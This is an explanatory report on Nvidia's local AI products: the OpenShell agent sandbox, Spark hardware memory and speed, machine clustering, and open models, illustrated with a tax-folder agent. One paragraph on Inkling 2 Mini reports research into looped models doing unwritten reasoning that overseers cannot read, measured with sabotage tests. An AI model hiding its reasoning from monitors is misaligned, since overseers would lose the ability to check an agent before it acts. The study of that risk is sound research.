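# Nvidia's local AI systems, OpenShell in Perplexity's Portable Computer, and open models that run on the device

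## What Nvidia announced in December 2026 and what was available

Most people use artificial intelligence that runs in a provider's data center. On December 1, 2026, the chip company Nvidia announced a group of products for running it on machines the customer owns. The company's blog post, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source Models...* (Delgado, 2026), lists a security program called OpenShell, a way to join up to eight small desktop computers, two versions of the Linux operating system for Nvidia-based laptops, and four AI models. Nvidia last changed the post on December 2.

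Delgado argues that the products give people control. AI systems have begun to act on people's behalf, he says, and open technology lets people choose which models to run, and where and how to run them. He adds that this makes the technology cheaper and safer.

The post was part of GTC Washington, D.C., one of Nvidia's conferences for developers and customers. Nvidia scheduled a day of workshops for November 30 and the conference itself for December 1 to 3, and invited policymakers and public-sector staff along with developers (NVIDIA, 2026). The theme was what the company now calls "super intelligence" and its benefits for American growth and science, which probably explains the "Give America" in Delgado's title. The conference was largely about data centers. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* that Nvidia vice president Ian Buck talked at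 the press briefing about $600 billion of investment this year and the 5.5 million US jobs that he said data centers support. Nvidia also promoted local machines, the alternative to data centers, and sells the chips for both, but local machines were a small part of the event.

### An agent and a folder of tax documents

Suppose a self-employed translator keeps a folder for the tax year with invoices, bank statements, photographed receipts and last year's return. She wants a program to list every expense she can deduct, match each one to a bank payment, and flag any without a receipt.

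Such a program uses a model, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. These numbers are called parameters, or weights. Perplexity, an AI search company that also makes a local agent called Portable Computer, offers its users a choice of local models with up to 27 billion parameters, according to TechSpot. Using a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and produces new tokens one at a time.

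A model only produces text, so to have it work with the files in a folder, the translator needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The harness sends the model her request and a list of available tools, such as one that lists files and one that reads them. The model outputs a short text request for the folder's contents. The harness fetches the file names, adds them to the text so far, and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a request for the January bank statement. The loop may repeat dozens of times before the model outputs a finished table of expenses. Together, the model and harness form an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by reading files, running tools and writing code.

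HotHardware's *Perplexity Portable Computer Turns NVIDIA DGX Spark Into An Out-Of-The-Box Local AI* divides a local setup into a model, a server and a harness. The server is a program that loads the model's weights into memory and runs inference whenever the harness requests it. It can run on the same laptop as the rest of the setup.

Tokens matter because cloud providers bill for them, and agents use a lot. A hundred pages of statements and receipts might come to 50,000 tokens. Once the harness has added those pages to the text, they go back to the model on every later round, so twenty more rounds make a million tokens of input. (Servers can save and reuse much of the earlier computation, and providers often charge less for the repeated part.)

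In the cloud version, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the text of the translator's bank statements leaves her machine. This is true even if the harness is an app on her desktop that reads the files there, so saying that an agent "runs on your computer" can be misleading. In the sense that matters for privacy, local execution means that both the model and the harness run on a machine that she or her organization holds. No provider can then read the statements or bill her per token, though she has paid for the machine and pays for its electricity.

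Products mix local and cloud processing. Nuñez (2026), in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer*, reported that with Perplexity's agent the model, the files and the work can all stay on the machine, that tasks start there by default, and that work completed locally uses no billing credits. The user may also send parts of a task to a stronger model in the cloud, which is called cloud escalation. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) reports a choice of more than 15 such models and describes a permission request before any content leaves the machine. If the translator approves escalation for a hard question about her home office, everything the harness includes in that step goes to a provider, but the rest of the folder doesn't have to.

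### How the parts fit together

Delgado describes the announcements as additions to every layer of a stack, and the tax example shows what the layers are.

The bottom layer is a computer with enough memory to hold the weights. Nvidia has three lines for this: RTX Spark, a family of Windows laptops and compact desktops; DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers; and the larger DGX Station. None of them was new in December. The RTX Spark compact desktops went on sale on November 18, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now*. The second layer is the operating system. RTX Spark machines are sold with Windows, but many of the tools for running and adjusting models come from Linux. The remaining layers are the model, with its server, and then the harness.

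The last part is the sandbox, which restricts the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. OpenShell is Nvidia's sandbox for agents, and it enforces a policy, or set of rules, that the user writes. Delgado gives the example of a programmer who lets a coding agent edit and test code inside one project without approving each step, while the rest of the computer stays off limits. The translator's policy could let the agent read the tax folder and write a single spreadsheet, and block access to everything else.

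Privacy and security come from different layers here. Running the model locally keeps the bank statements away from a model provider, but the agent could still delete the folder by mistake or, if it has a network connection, post the contents to a website. A sandbox can prevent both, but if the agent's model runs in the cloud, the provider still receives the statements. The translator needs both a local model and a sandbox, and on December 1 they were at different stages of readiness.

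### What a customer could get

The models are the clearest case. Delgado lists four under "new powerful open models", but none of them came out at the conference. "Open" here means at least open-weight, so others can download the weights and run them under a stated licence. Two of the four were already out. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) dates from October 15 and promotes the model for desktop use on Apple's Mac Studio, so it does not need an Nvidia machine. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) followed on November 20 with a model small enough for a laptop.

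Nvidia's own two models were not yet available. Its press release on open models gives early 2027 for Nemotron 4 Super, the first of a new family. The summary at the top of the release uses the present tense, saying the model "delivers the highest efficiency in its class", but further down the new architecture is only "slated to deliver" it. The second wording is more reliable, because nobody outside Nvidia and its partners could yet download the model and check. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Decision makes quick choices inside an agent's work, such as whether a request needs a larger model. It was due in mid-December, according to both Hintze, in *KI-Agenten auf Speed*, and 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that also gives the model's size as 8 billion parameters.

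Only the clustering and the Linux support were both new and usable on the day. Nvidia had updated NVIDIA Sync, its app for setting up groups of DGX Spark machines, to handle eight of them. Together, eight machines can hold a model as large as Muse Spark Open, which is far too big for one. Connecting eight also requires a network switch, while up to four can be cabled directly to each other.

Linux support came with more warnings. Endicott (2026) reported in *You can now run Linux on NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops* that owners could install Ubuntu or Omarchy alongside Windows 11. Ubuntu is one of the most widely used versions of Linux, and Omarchy is a newer version that Nvidia describes as designed around agents. Both are experimental, and Delgado warns that compatibility may vary by device and task. Sneddon (2026) noted in *NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops can now run Ubuntu (experimentally)* that Canonical,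 the company behind Ubuntu, calls its build a "concept image". Rudra (2026) counted eight compatible laptops from five manufacturers in *Ubuntu Has an Image for RTX Spark Laptops*. Omarchy worked only on ASUS and Dell systems at first.

The table gives each item's status on the latest date for which there is evidence. An explanation of the two OpenShell entries follows the table.

| Item | Status | Latest evidence | Source |
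|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell in Portable Computer for Windows | Promised as a beta for the week of December 1; no report of its release found | December 6, 2026 | Delgado; news search |
| OpenShell in ServiceNow's Arc | Announced as "coming"; whether customers could get Arc is unclear | December 2, 2026 | Delgado |
| Clusters of eight DGX Spark machines | Available | December 2, 2026 | Delgado |
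| Ubuntu on RTX Spark laptops | Experimental; open to anyone with one of eight laptops | December 3, 2026 | Rudra |
| Omarchy on RTX Spark laptops | Experimental; ASUS and Dell only | December 2, 2026 | Delgado |
| Nemotron 4 Super | Promised for early 2027 | December 1, 2026 | NVIDIA |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | Promised for mid-December 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Available since November 20, before the conference | November 20, 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab |
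| Muse Spark Open | Available since October 15, before the conference | October 15, 2026 | Meta |

Nvidia described the Perplexity arrangement in three ways. In Delgado's list of highlights, OpenShell "is coming to" Portable Computer. His fuller account is narrower, saying that Perplexity is enabling it in beta in its Windows app, "coming later this week". A companion Nvidia press release published the same day lists Perplexity among ten American companies that have already "adopted" OpenShell. These statements can all be true if "adopted" means "decided to use". But someone who saw only the press release would reasonably conclude that Perplexity's customers already had the sandbox, and on December 1 at least the Windows users did not.

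December 1 was a Tuesday, so "later this week" meant by that weekend. A search of news coverage on December 6 found no report that the beta had come out. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the search did not cover Perplexity's changelog or the X account where Nvidia had promised to post updates, and a beta can easily come out without a news story.

Portable Computer worked without any of this. Perplexity launched it in August for DGX Spark and for Linux machines with Nvidia graphics cards, and was adding it to the Windows app by mid-September, according to Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026). The beta would therefore add a sandbox to an agent that people were already using on their own files. In the autumn, a translator with a suitable Windows PC could have given the agent her tax folder, and only Perplexity's app and Windows would have limited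 what it did.

Delgado's descriptions of Arc, an agent for office computers from the business-software company ServiceNow, are harder to reconcile. Delgado lists Arc with Portable Computer as a product to which OpenShell "is coming", but a few paragraphs later writes that ServiceNow built Arc on OpenShell "from the ground up". An agent built on that sandbox from the start would already include it. Perhaps Arc itself was not yet available to customers, but Delgado gives no release date.

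## The hardware: how large a model fits and how fast it runs

On an ordinary PC, Portable Computer needs an Nvidia graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's local AI agent comes to Windows*. One model it can run, according to the article, is Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for new models, the weights alone take up 54 GB, so they fit on a 24 GB card only after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. How fast the model generates text depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes the chip can read from memory each second.

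### The machines and their memory

Most desktop PCs built for games or AI have main memory for the processor and separate, much faster memory on the graphics card (VRAM). A model runs at full speed only if it fits in VRAM. Otherwise, the server has to keep some of the weights in main memory, which slows down every token. The RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, has 32 GB of VRAM and a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. Nvidia launched it in January 2025 at $1,999, but memory has become scarcer since then and shops may well charge more. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a card for professional workstations, has 96 GB, according to Dell.

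RTX Spark and DGX Spark machines instead have unified memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. This lets a laptop have 128 GB, but the memory is slower than a graphics card's own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* compares the DGX Spark's bandwidth, 273 GB/s for the whole chip, with the 672 GB/s that the RTX 5070, a mid-range card, has for its 12 GB of graphics memory alone. StorageReview, a hardware-testing site, calls the choice between the two kinds of memory the defining question for a local AI desktop in 2026.

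Unified memory also has to hold the operating system and every open program, so a laptop with 24 GB of it has less room for a model than a PC with a 24 GB graphics card. The agent and the user's other programs also share one graphics processor. *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a setting in Nvidia's app that gives priority to either the agent or the other programs.

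RTX Spark laptops started shipping on October 16 (Roach, 2026, *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*). Pre-order prices ranged from $2,599 for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra to $3,799 for Dell's XPS 16 (Hunt, 2026, *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?*). Nvidia advertises 128 GB of memory, but that is the maximum. *Preisübersicht* (Timm) lists versions with 24, 32, 48, 64 and 128 GB, and the cheapest Surface in Germany costs €2,899 and has 24 GB. In *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, Chiappetta (2026) praised the unified memory and AI performance but considered the price a drawback.

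Buyers who want 128 GB of memory pay much more. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared prices on manufacturers' US stores on November 28. RTX Spark compact desktops with 128 GB cost $5,999.99 from Microsoft and $7,590 from Dell. A machine with the same amount of memory and an AMD chip cost $3,499.99.

The older DGX Spark reached reviewers in October 2025, according to StorageReview's *Dell Pro Max with GB10 Review*. Nvidia raised its own price from $3,999 to $4,699 in February 2026 because of a memory shortage, according to *How to Run Your Own Local LLM* (2026). Other manufacturers sell machines with the same GB10 chip under their own names. In the November comparison, ASUS's version cost $5,999 but had sold out, and Dell's cost $7,901. Schilling (2026) reported in *Bis zu acht Systeme im Verbund* that a DGX Spark with 64 GB went on sale in late October.

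Much less is public about the DGX Station. *Nvidia RTX Spark Superchip* (2026), a short summary on a personal website, lists 750 GB of unified memory for the Windows version, which Nvidia was still preparing in June.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | US price | On sale since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Spark laptops | 24 to 128 GB, unified | No figure found | From $2,599 | October 16, 2026 | Timm; Roach |
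| RTX Spark compact desktops | Up to 128 GB, unified | No figure found | $5,999.99 to $7,590 with 128 GB | November 18, 2026 | Voltgrid News; TechPowerUp |
| DGX Spark and other GB10 machines | 64 or 128 GB, unified | 273 GB/s | $5,999 to $7,901 with 128 GB | October 2025 | NVIDIA; Voltgrid News |
| DGX Station | 750 GB, unified (Windows version) | No figure found | No figure found | No date found | *Nvidia RTX Spark Superchip* |
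| RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB, graphics memory | 1,800 GB/s | $1,999 at launch | January 2025 | Tom's Hardware |

### Whether a model fits

The size of a model's weights in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per weight, divided by eight bits per byte. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 GB at 16 bits, 27 GB at 8 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB card, with useful room left over.

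To reduce weights from 16 bits to 4, quantization software typically divides them into small blocks and finds the largest weight in each. It then rounds every weight in the block to one of the 16 levels that 4 bits can represent, and stores each weight's level number and one scale factor for the block. The rounding introduces small errors throughout the model. Kampman (2026), in *Local AI clustering with Dell's Pro Max GB10*, describes this as trading accuracy for size.

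Real files are larger than this calculation suggests because the scale factors take up space and developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B is about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 5 bits per weight. Nvidia's 4-bit version of GLM 5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, takes about 470 GB, also about 5 bits per weight. Five bits per weight is therefore a better estimate for checking whether a "4-bit" model will fit.

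The context, meaning all the text the model is working on, needs memory too. For each token in it, the server keeps some intermediate results from the model's layers, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. This store is the context cache. In a common design, each layer keeps two lists of numbers per token. Take a model with 64 layers and 1,024 numbers per list, at two bytes each:

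2 lists × 64 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = about 262,000 bytes per token

The translator's 50,000 tokens of statements and receipts would then need 13 GB of cache. With 17 GB of weights, the total is 30 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card and a tight fit on an RTX 5090. Many newer models keep a full cache in only some of their layers. If a quarter of the layers do, the cache shrinks to about 3.3 GB and the total to a little over 20 GB. So 24 GB is a workable minimum for a quantized 27-billion-parameter model, but how long a document it can handle depends on the model's design.

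### How fast a model writes

Once a model fits in memory, adding more memory doesn't make it faster. StorageReview found that Dell's 64 GB and 128 GB versions of the DGX Spark performed the same until the smaller one ran out of memory, according to Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026).

To produce a token, the chip runs a calculation with every weight the model uses. The weights are far too large for the small, fast stores inside the chip, so it has to read them from memory again for each new token. This sets a limit:

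tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

A dense model like Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its weights for every token. A DGX Spark can read 273 GB from memory per second and the quantized weights take up 17 GB, so the limit is about 16 tokens per second. Quantization makes the model faster as well as smaller, because with the unquantized weights the limit would be about 5 tokens per second.

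A mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its weights for each token. Many of its layers contain a large number of separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion per token still needs about 19 GB of memory at 5 bits per weight, since the next token may need any of the experts. But the chip reads only about 1.9 GB per token, which raises the speed limit to about 145 tokens per second. Such models suit machines with plenty of slow memory, like the DGX Spark.

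The next table compares this limit with measured speeds for one user.

| Machine and model | Read per token | Limit (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Source of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell GB10, Qwen 3.8 27B, 4 bits | 17 GB | 16 | 11.0 | Voltgrid News |
| Corsair desktop with a 608 GB/s Intel card, same model | 17 GB | 36 | 19.8 | Voltgrid News |
| DGX Spark, Qwen3-32B (dense), 16 bits | 64 GB | 4.3 | 3.7 | XRPL Commons |
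| DGX Spark, Qwen3.6-35B (3 billion parameters per token), 4 bits | 1.9 GB | 145 | 81 | noze |
| RTX 5090, Qwen 3.8 27B, 4 bits | 17 GB | 106 | 131 | NVIDIA |

The first two results come from StorageReview's tests. The 16-bit result is from XRPL Commons' *50+ Tokens/sec on a Desktop*, which puts real systems at 50 to 70% of the theoretical limit. Dell's 11.0, Corsair's 19.8 and the 81 tokens per second from noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* fall in that range, while the dense 16-bit model exceeded it. On the same kind of machine, the mixture-of-experts model generated text about seven times as fast as the dense one, though it has more parameters.

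The RTX 5090 result is above the limit because Nvidia measured it with multi-token prediction. With this method, the model uses little computation to guess the next few tokens, then checks them all in one pass through the weights. The formula limits passes per second, and a pass can yield more than one token when guesses are correct. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so Nvidia's 131 tokens per second may not apply to the translator's receipts.

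StorageReview's tests also help estimate the missing bandwidth figure for RTX Spark. An ASUS desktop with that chip produced 13.1 tokens per second on Qwen 3.8 27B. Without multi-token prediction, that speed requires at least 223 GB/s or so (13.1 × 17 GB). Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* says the chip is the same GB10 used in the DGX Spark, so a bandwidth near 273 GB/s is a reasonable guess. Android Authority gives 600 GB/s for RTX Spark, but that is the speed of the link between the main processor and the graphics processor. As Voltgrid News warns, the ASUS ran Windows and the Dell ran Linux, and StorageReview didn't publish the prompt length for the ASUS test. The small difference between 13.1 and 11.0 tokens per second may therefore have little to do with the chips.

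These speeds matter more for an agent than in a chat. If the translator's agent takes 40 rounds and writes 300 tokens in each, its 12,000 tokens take 18 minutes at 11 tokens per second and two and a half minutes at 81. Long documents slow generation further because the chip has to read the context cache along with the weights. With the 13 GB cache from the earlier example, the DGX Spark's limit for the dense model drops from 16 tokens per second to 9.

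The machine generates more tokens per second in total when it handles several requests at once, because one pass through the weights can serve all of them. When StorageReview sent the ASUS desktop eight requests at once, its total rose to 40.0 tokens per second, but each request got only 5. A small office might accept that speed for jobs that run overnight.

### What "1 petaflop" tells a buyer

Nvidia advertises "up to 1 petaflop" of AI performance, or a million billion arithmetic operations per second, for both the DGX Spark and RTX Spark. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, so a dense 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token. At one petaflop, the chip could do the arithmetic for about 18,500 tokens per second, but StorageReview measured 11. When a model writes for one user, the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time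 waiting for data from memory, so doubling the petaflops without changing the memory bandwidth would make almost no difference to speed.

Arithmetic speed does matter when the model reads its input, because the server can process thousands of tokens in a single pass through the weights. Reading the translator's 50,000 tokens takes about 2.7 million billion operations, or under three seconds at a full petaflop. Arithmetic speed also matters for training and for generating images.

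In practice it will take longer. The petaflop figure applies only to 4-bit arithmetic, and ITPro's *The Dell Pro Max with GB10* lists at most 170 teraflops (0.17 petaflops) at 16 bits. According to the study guide *NVIDIA DGX Spark*, the petaflop figure also depends on structured sparsity, in which the chip skips weights that are zero in a regular pattern. Developers have to prepare a model specially for this, and most don't.

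Both machines are rated at "up to 1 petaflop", so that number doesn't help in choosing between them either. The RTX Spark chip draws 45 to 80 watts, according to NVIDIA, while the chip in the DGX Spark draws 140, according to Tom's Hardware. A thin laptop with the RTX Spark probably can't sustain its top speed for as long as the DGX Spark can.

### Linking machines together

The largest open-weight models don't fit on one DGX Spark at any reasonable precision. Eight machines with 128 GB each have a combined 1,024 GB of memory. At the November prices, they would cost about $48,000 to $63,000, plus the network switch.

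StorageReview says developers can also buy a cluster to learn how larger systems work, and it thinks this reason may matter more to Nvidia's actual customers.

The simpler of the two main ways to divide a model among machines is to give each machine some of the layers. Each token's calculation passes from one machine to the next, so little data crosses the network. But for a single user, only one machine works at a time, so the cluster generates text no faster than one machine with enough memory would. A user on Nvidia's developer forum ran a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them in use per token, across two machines this way. The post, *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B (2-bit GGUF)*, reports about 5.2 tokens per second, even with most weights cut to around 2 bits.

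The other way, tensor parallelism, divides every layer among the machines. They all read their share of the weights at the same time, which in principle makes eight machines eight times as fast as one. But they must combine their partial results in each layer before the next can begin, and this happens dozens of times for every token. Each exchange is small, so the delay in starting it matters more than how much data the cable can carry per second.

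The cables between machines also carry data at less than a tenth of the memory bandwidth. OpenZeka's *Building a High-Speed AI Cluster with 4 DGX Spark Systems* reports about 200 gigabits per second (25 GB/s). To reach this speed, software has to use both network interfaces and write directly into the other machine's memory. In *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, Geerling got 106 gigabits per second with ordinary networking.

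In October, NVIDIA (2026) published inference tests on eight machines. Qwen 3.8 27B ran at about 12 tokens per second on one machine and 52 on eight, a 4.43-fold gain. One machine takes about 83 milliseconds per token. Dividing the work perfectly among eight would cut that to about 10, but the cluster took 19, so nearly half its time went on communication and other work that adding machines doesn't speed up. The 4.43-fold gain depends on special communication software that Nvidia said it had been "evaluating". Without it, the gain was 3.05-fold, or about 36 tokens per second.

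Memory is the better reason to link eight machines. On four machines, the 470 GB version of GLM 5.3 would leave only 42 GB free for the context and four operating systems, and Nvidia says it wouldn't start. On eight, it wrote 31 tokens per second for one user and read input at 1,600 tokens per second, so the translator's documents would take about half a minute to read. With eight users, the total was 67 tokens per second. Nvidia also gives 18 tokens per second for each of the eight, which would add up to 144, but the total probably counts the time spent reading input and the per-user figure doesn't. These speeds are usable for a model of this size, but Nvidia measured them itself and used multi-token prediction. Delgado gives no speed for Muse Spark Open on such a cluster.

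HotHardware's *Dell Pro Max GB10 Review*, an independent test, found that adding a second machine raised the writing speed of a 27-billion-parameter model by about half and halved the wait for the first token, which saved minutes with 100,000 tokens of context. Another independent test, Classmethod's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units*, measured 76 tokens per second on a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. That is faster than Nvidia's result for GLM 5.3 on eight machines, at about a quarter of the price. Two machines may therefore be the better choice for someone who doesn't need the very largest models.

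The speedup that Nvidia highlighted in December is for training a small model. Delgado writes that eight machines train the model, which has 896.5 million parameters, over seven times as fast as one. Nvidia's October post gives the exact figure as 7.79, close to a perfect eight. The model takes up less than 2 GB at 16 bits, so every machine can hold a complete copy and process its own share of the training text. The machines need to combine their results only once per training step, after each has processed many tokens. Nvidia explains that clusters scale almost perfectly when the machines seldom need to communicate and less well when they often do. Answering a question with a large model requires frequent communication, because the model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one. The relevant speedup for that task is 4.43, or 3.05 with standard software.

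## The open models offered for local agents

The models in Nvidia's announcement range from 8 billion to 816 billion parameters. The smallest should fit on almost any recent laptop, and the largest needs a cluster of eight DGX Sparks. Delgado calls them all "open", a word that can refer to several different permissions.

### What "open" allows

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the translator could copy one to her laptop and use it offline. She could also train it a little further on her own examples (fine-tuning).

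"Open source" is a stricter term. For ordinary software, it means that people can read the code, change it, and use and share the result for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the definition and a list of licences that meet it. This definition fits models poorly because people don't write the weights. Training produces them from an enormous amount of text, and reading them reveals little about why a model behaves as it does. Someone who wants to rebuild the model also needs the training code and data. The Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI therefore requires the code and a detailed description of the data, though not always the data itself.

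Open training data means that the developer publishes the data as well. Free commercial use depends only on the licence, so a developer can allow it and still keep all the training data secret.

The models on offer have different licences. Inkling 2 Mini has the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the guide *Inkling 2 Mini* from Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models. This common open source licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the legal notices, but it doesn't require the developer to publish training data.

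The download page for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of Nvidia's current models, lists its licence as OpenMDW-1.1, which Nvidia describes as a permissive licence designed for AI models. Unsloth's page for another Nemotron model, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, links to Nvidia's datasets for the main training and for the later stages. Briski (2026) also promises "recipes", or training instructions, in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*. Outsiders can examine at least part of the training data, though the links don't establish that Nvidia published all of it.

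Muse Spark Open has the most restrictive licence of the group. Meta wrote its own, the Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so a business has to check whether it qualifies. Fernandez (2026), in *Muse Spark Open*, notes that the Open Source Initiative doesn't recognize this licence and advises companies to have a lawyer read it before they build anything. Nvidia's title uses the phrase "Open Source Models", which is wrong for Muse Spark Open.

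### Nemotron 4 Super

Nvidia has only announced Nemotron 4 Super, which is for agents that work for a long time on code or office tasks. Two other sizes will follow, Ultra for harder work and Lightning for low-cost routine jobs. DoNews' *英伟达发布 Nemotron 4 Super 开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a parameter count for Nemotron 3.5 Decision but does not give Super's parameter count, context length or licence.

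Nvidia gives only one figure, an expected token throughput of up to five times as much on coding, mathematics and multilingual benchmarks, at what it calls frontier accuracy. Hintze takes this as a comparison with similar models but doesn't name them. Throughput is the total number of tokens a system processes in a given time, and 凤凰网 explains that it determines how many users one graphics processor can serve. For a single user on a laptop, speed depends mostly on how many gigabytes the chip reads per token, so a fivefold gain in a data center could be much smaller at home.

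The best guide to Nemotron 4 Super's size is probably Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the existing model in the same tier. It has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token, and a million-token context, according to gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026). Its 4-bit version runs on one DGX Spark. If Nemotron 4 Super is about as large, it will need a machine with 128 GB of memory, and most RTX Spark laptops have less.

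### Nemotron 3.5 Decision

An agent makes many small choices. When the translator's agent opens a file, it has to decide whether the file is a receipt, a bank statement or neither, and which tool should read it. The main model can make these choices, but it is slow and may write a paragraph of reasoning first.

A decision model takes over these choices. In a typical setup, the harness sends it a short text containing the item and a list of permitted answers, such as "receipt", "bank statement" and "other". The model outputs one of them, and ordinary code in the harness handles the remaining steps. According to 凤凰网, Nvidia's examples are sorting customer-service tickets, picking a specialized tool, and judging whether a request should go to a larger model or a person.

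The savings can be large. A quantized 27-billion-parameter model needs at least 62 milliseconds per token on a DGX Spark, so 200 tokens of reasoning take more than 12 seconds. An 8-billion-parameter model at about 5 bits per weight needs 18 milliseconds per token and might answer with a single one. (This is an estimate from memory bandwidth. Nvidia has given no speed for the model.)

There is also some evidence that routing requests by difficulty saves resources. Researchers in Stanford's Hazy Research group built a system that kept easy questions on local hardware and sent hard ones to the cloud. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, reports that it used 60 to 80% less energy, computation and money than sending everything to the cloud. The group used its own router, so the result shows what the approach can save but doesn't measure how well Nvidia's model routes requests.

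Routing is difficult because the decision model has to route a request before any model has tried to answer it. The answer to a simple-looking question like "Can I deduct my desk?" may depend on the tax rules for home offices. If the router keeps that question local, the translator may get a confident wrong answer. If it sends too many questions to the cloud, she pays for tokens she didn't need and, unless the app asks her first, sends out text she meant to keep on her device. NVIDIA describes the model as "post-trainable", so a company could train it further on old tickets whose correct destination it already knows, but a single user has no such collection.

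Delgado mentions this kind of routing in ServiceNow's Arc, which uses Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard tool to send queries to cheaper models and escalate when needed. He doesn't connect Nemotron 3.5 Decision with Portable Computer. Nemotron 3.5 Decision, too, has only been announced so far, with no scores that others can check.

### Inkling 2 Mini

Of the models in the announcement, Inkling 2 Mini best fits the idea of a local agent. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released it for coding assistants, tool-using agents and chat. It accepts text and images and has a context window of up to a million tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

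The model is a looped transformer, an unusual design. In most language models, each token passes through each layer once. According to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token goes through 48 layer steps. The repeated steps use the same weights, so they take more time but no extra memory. The model has 26.4 billion parameters and activates 3.4 billion per token, or 5.4 billion by Thinking Machines Lab's count, which includes the repeats.

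The company reports 48.2% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of software tasks, and 46.5% on the Vals Index, and says both are the best results for an open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B is ahead on some other coding tests. Unsloth also reports 77.9% on the hard part of SWE-bench Pro v2, which has only 51 tasks. Each task is therefore worth about two percentage points, and chance alone could easily move the score by six points. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that test setups differ between models, which makes small leads even less meaningful.

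Thinking Machines Lab found that more looping passes improved results on long documents but not on tests of knowledge, which depends mainly on the total number of parameters. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual accuracy, Inkling 2 Mini does about as well as other models of its size. The company's remedy is web search, where it reports leading scores for open models of similar size. The translator's agent should therefore look up this year's deduction rules rather than rely on what the model learned in training, but searching requires a network connection and sends the search terms off her machine.

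Looped models also raise a safety question, because people who oversee agents often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and a looped model can do more reasoning without writing it down. Thinking Machines Lab studied this with a research version whose number of loops can vary. It measured the model's time horizon without written reasoning, which is roughly how long a task can take a person and still be within the model's reach. The horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. With more loops, the written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and sabotage tests showed no upward trend. A job like the tax folder would take a person far longer than 37 seconds, so for now the model would still have to write out most of its planning.

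The official version of Inkling 2 Mini takes up about 20 GB. According to TrustList, Thinking Machines Lab says one DGX Spark or an Apple computer with 32 GB of memory is enough, and recommends 32 GB on other graphics cards. Machines with less memory can run more heavily quantized versions. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026), a collection of speed tests on home computers, lists 59.7 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, 152 on the older RTX 3090 with modified software, and 20.8 for a 3-bit version on a 16 GB AMD card. The older card was probably faster than the RTX 4090 because the software for looped models was only days old, so these speeds may change quickly.

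### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is about 31 times as large as Inkling 2 Mini. Fernandez writes that it has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them per token, picking 8 of 256 experts in each layer that has experts. It takes in text, images, audio and video, produces text, and has a context window of a million tokens. Meta built it for coding and long, multi-step tasks.

The smallest setup Meta promotes is two Mac Studio computers, each with Apple's M5 Ultra chip and 512 GB of memory. Fernandez cautioned that, as of October 21, Apple had not delivered the required machines and nobody knew their final price. By November 25, RigBase had a test result from an M5 Ultra with 96 GB, so at least a smaller version had reached an owner. Nvidia's alternative is the eight-machine DGX Spark cluster, which costs roughly as much as a luxury car.

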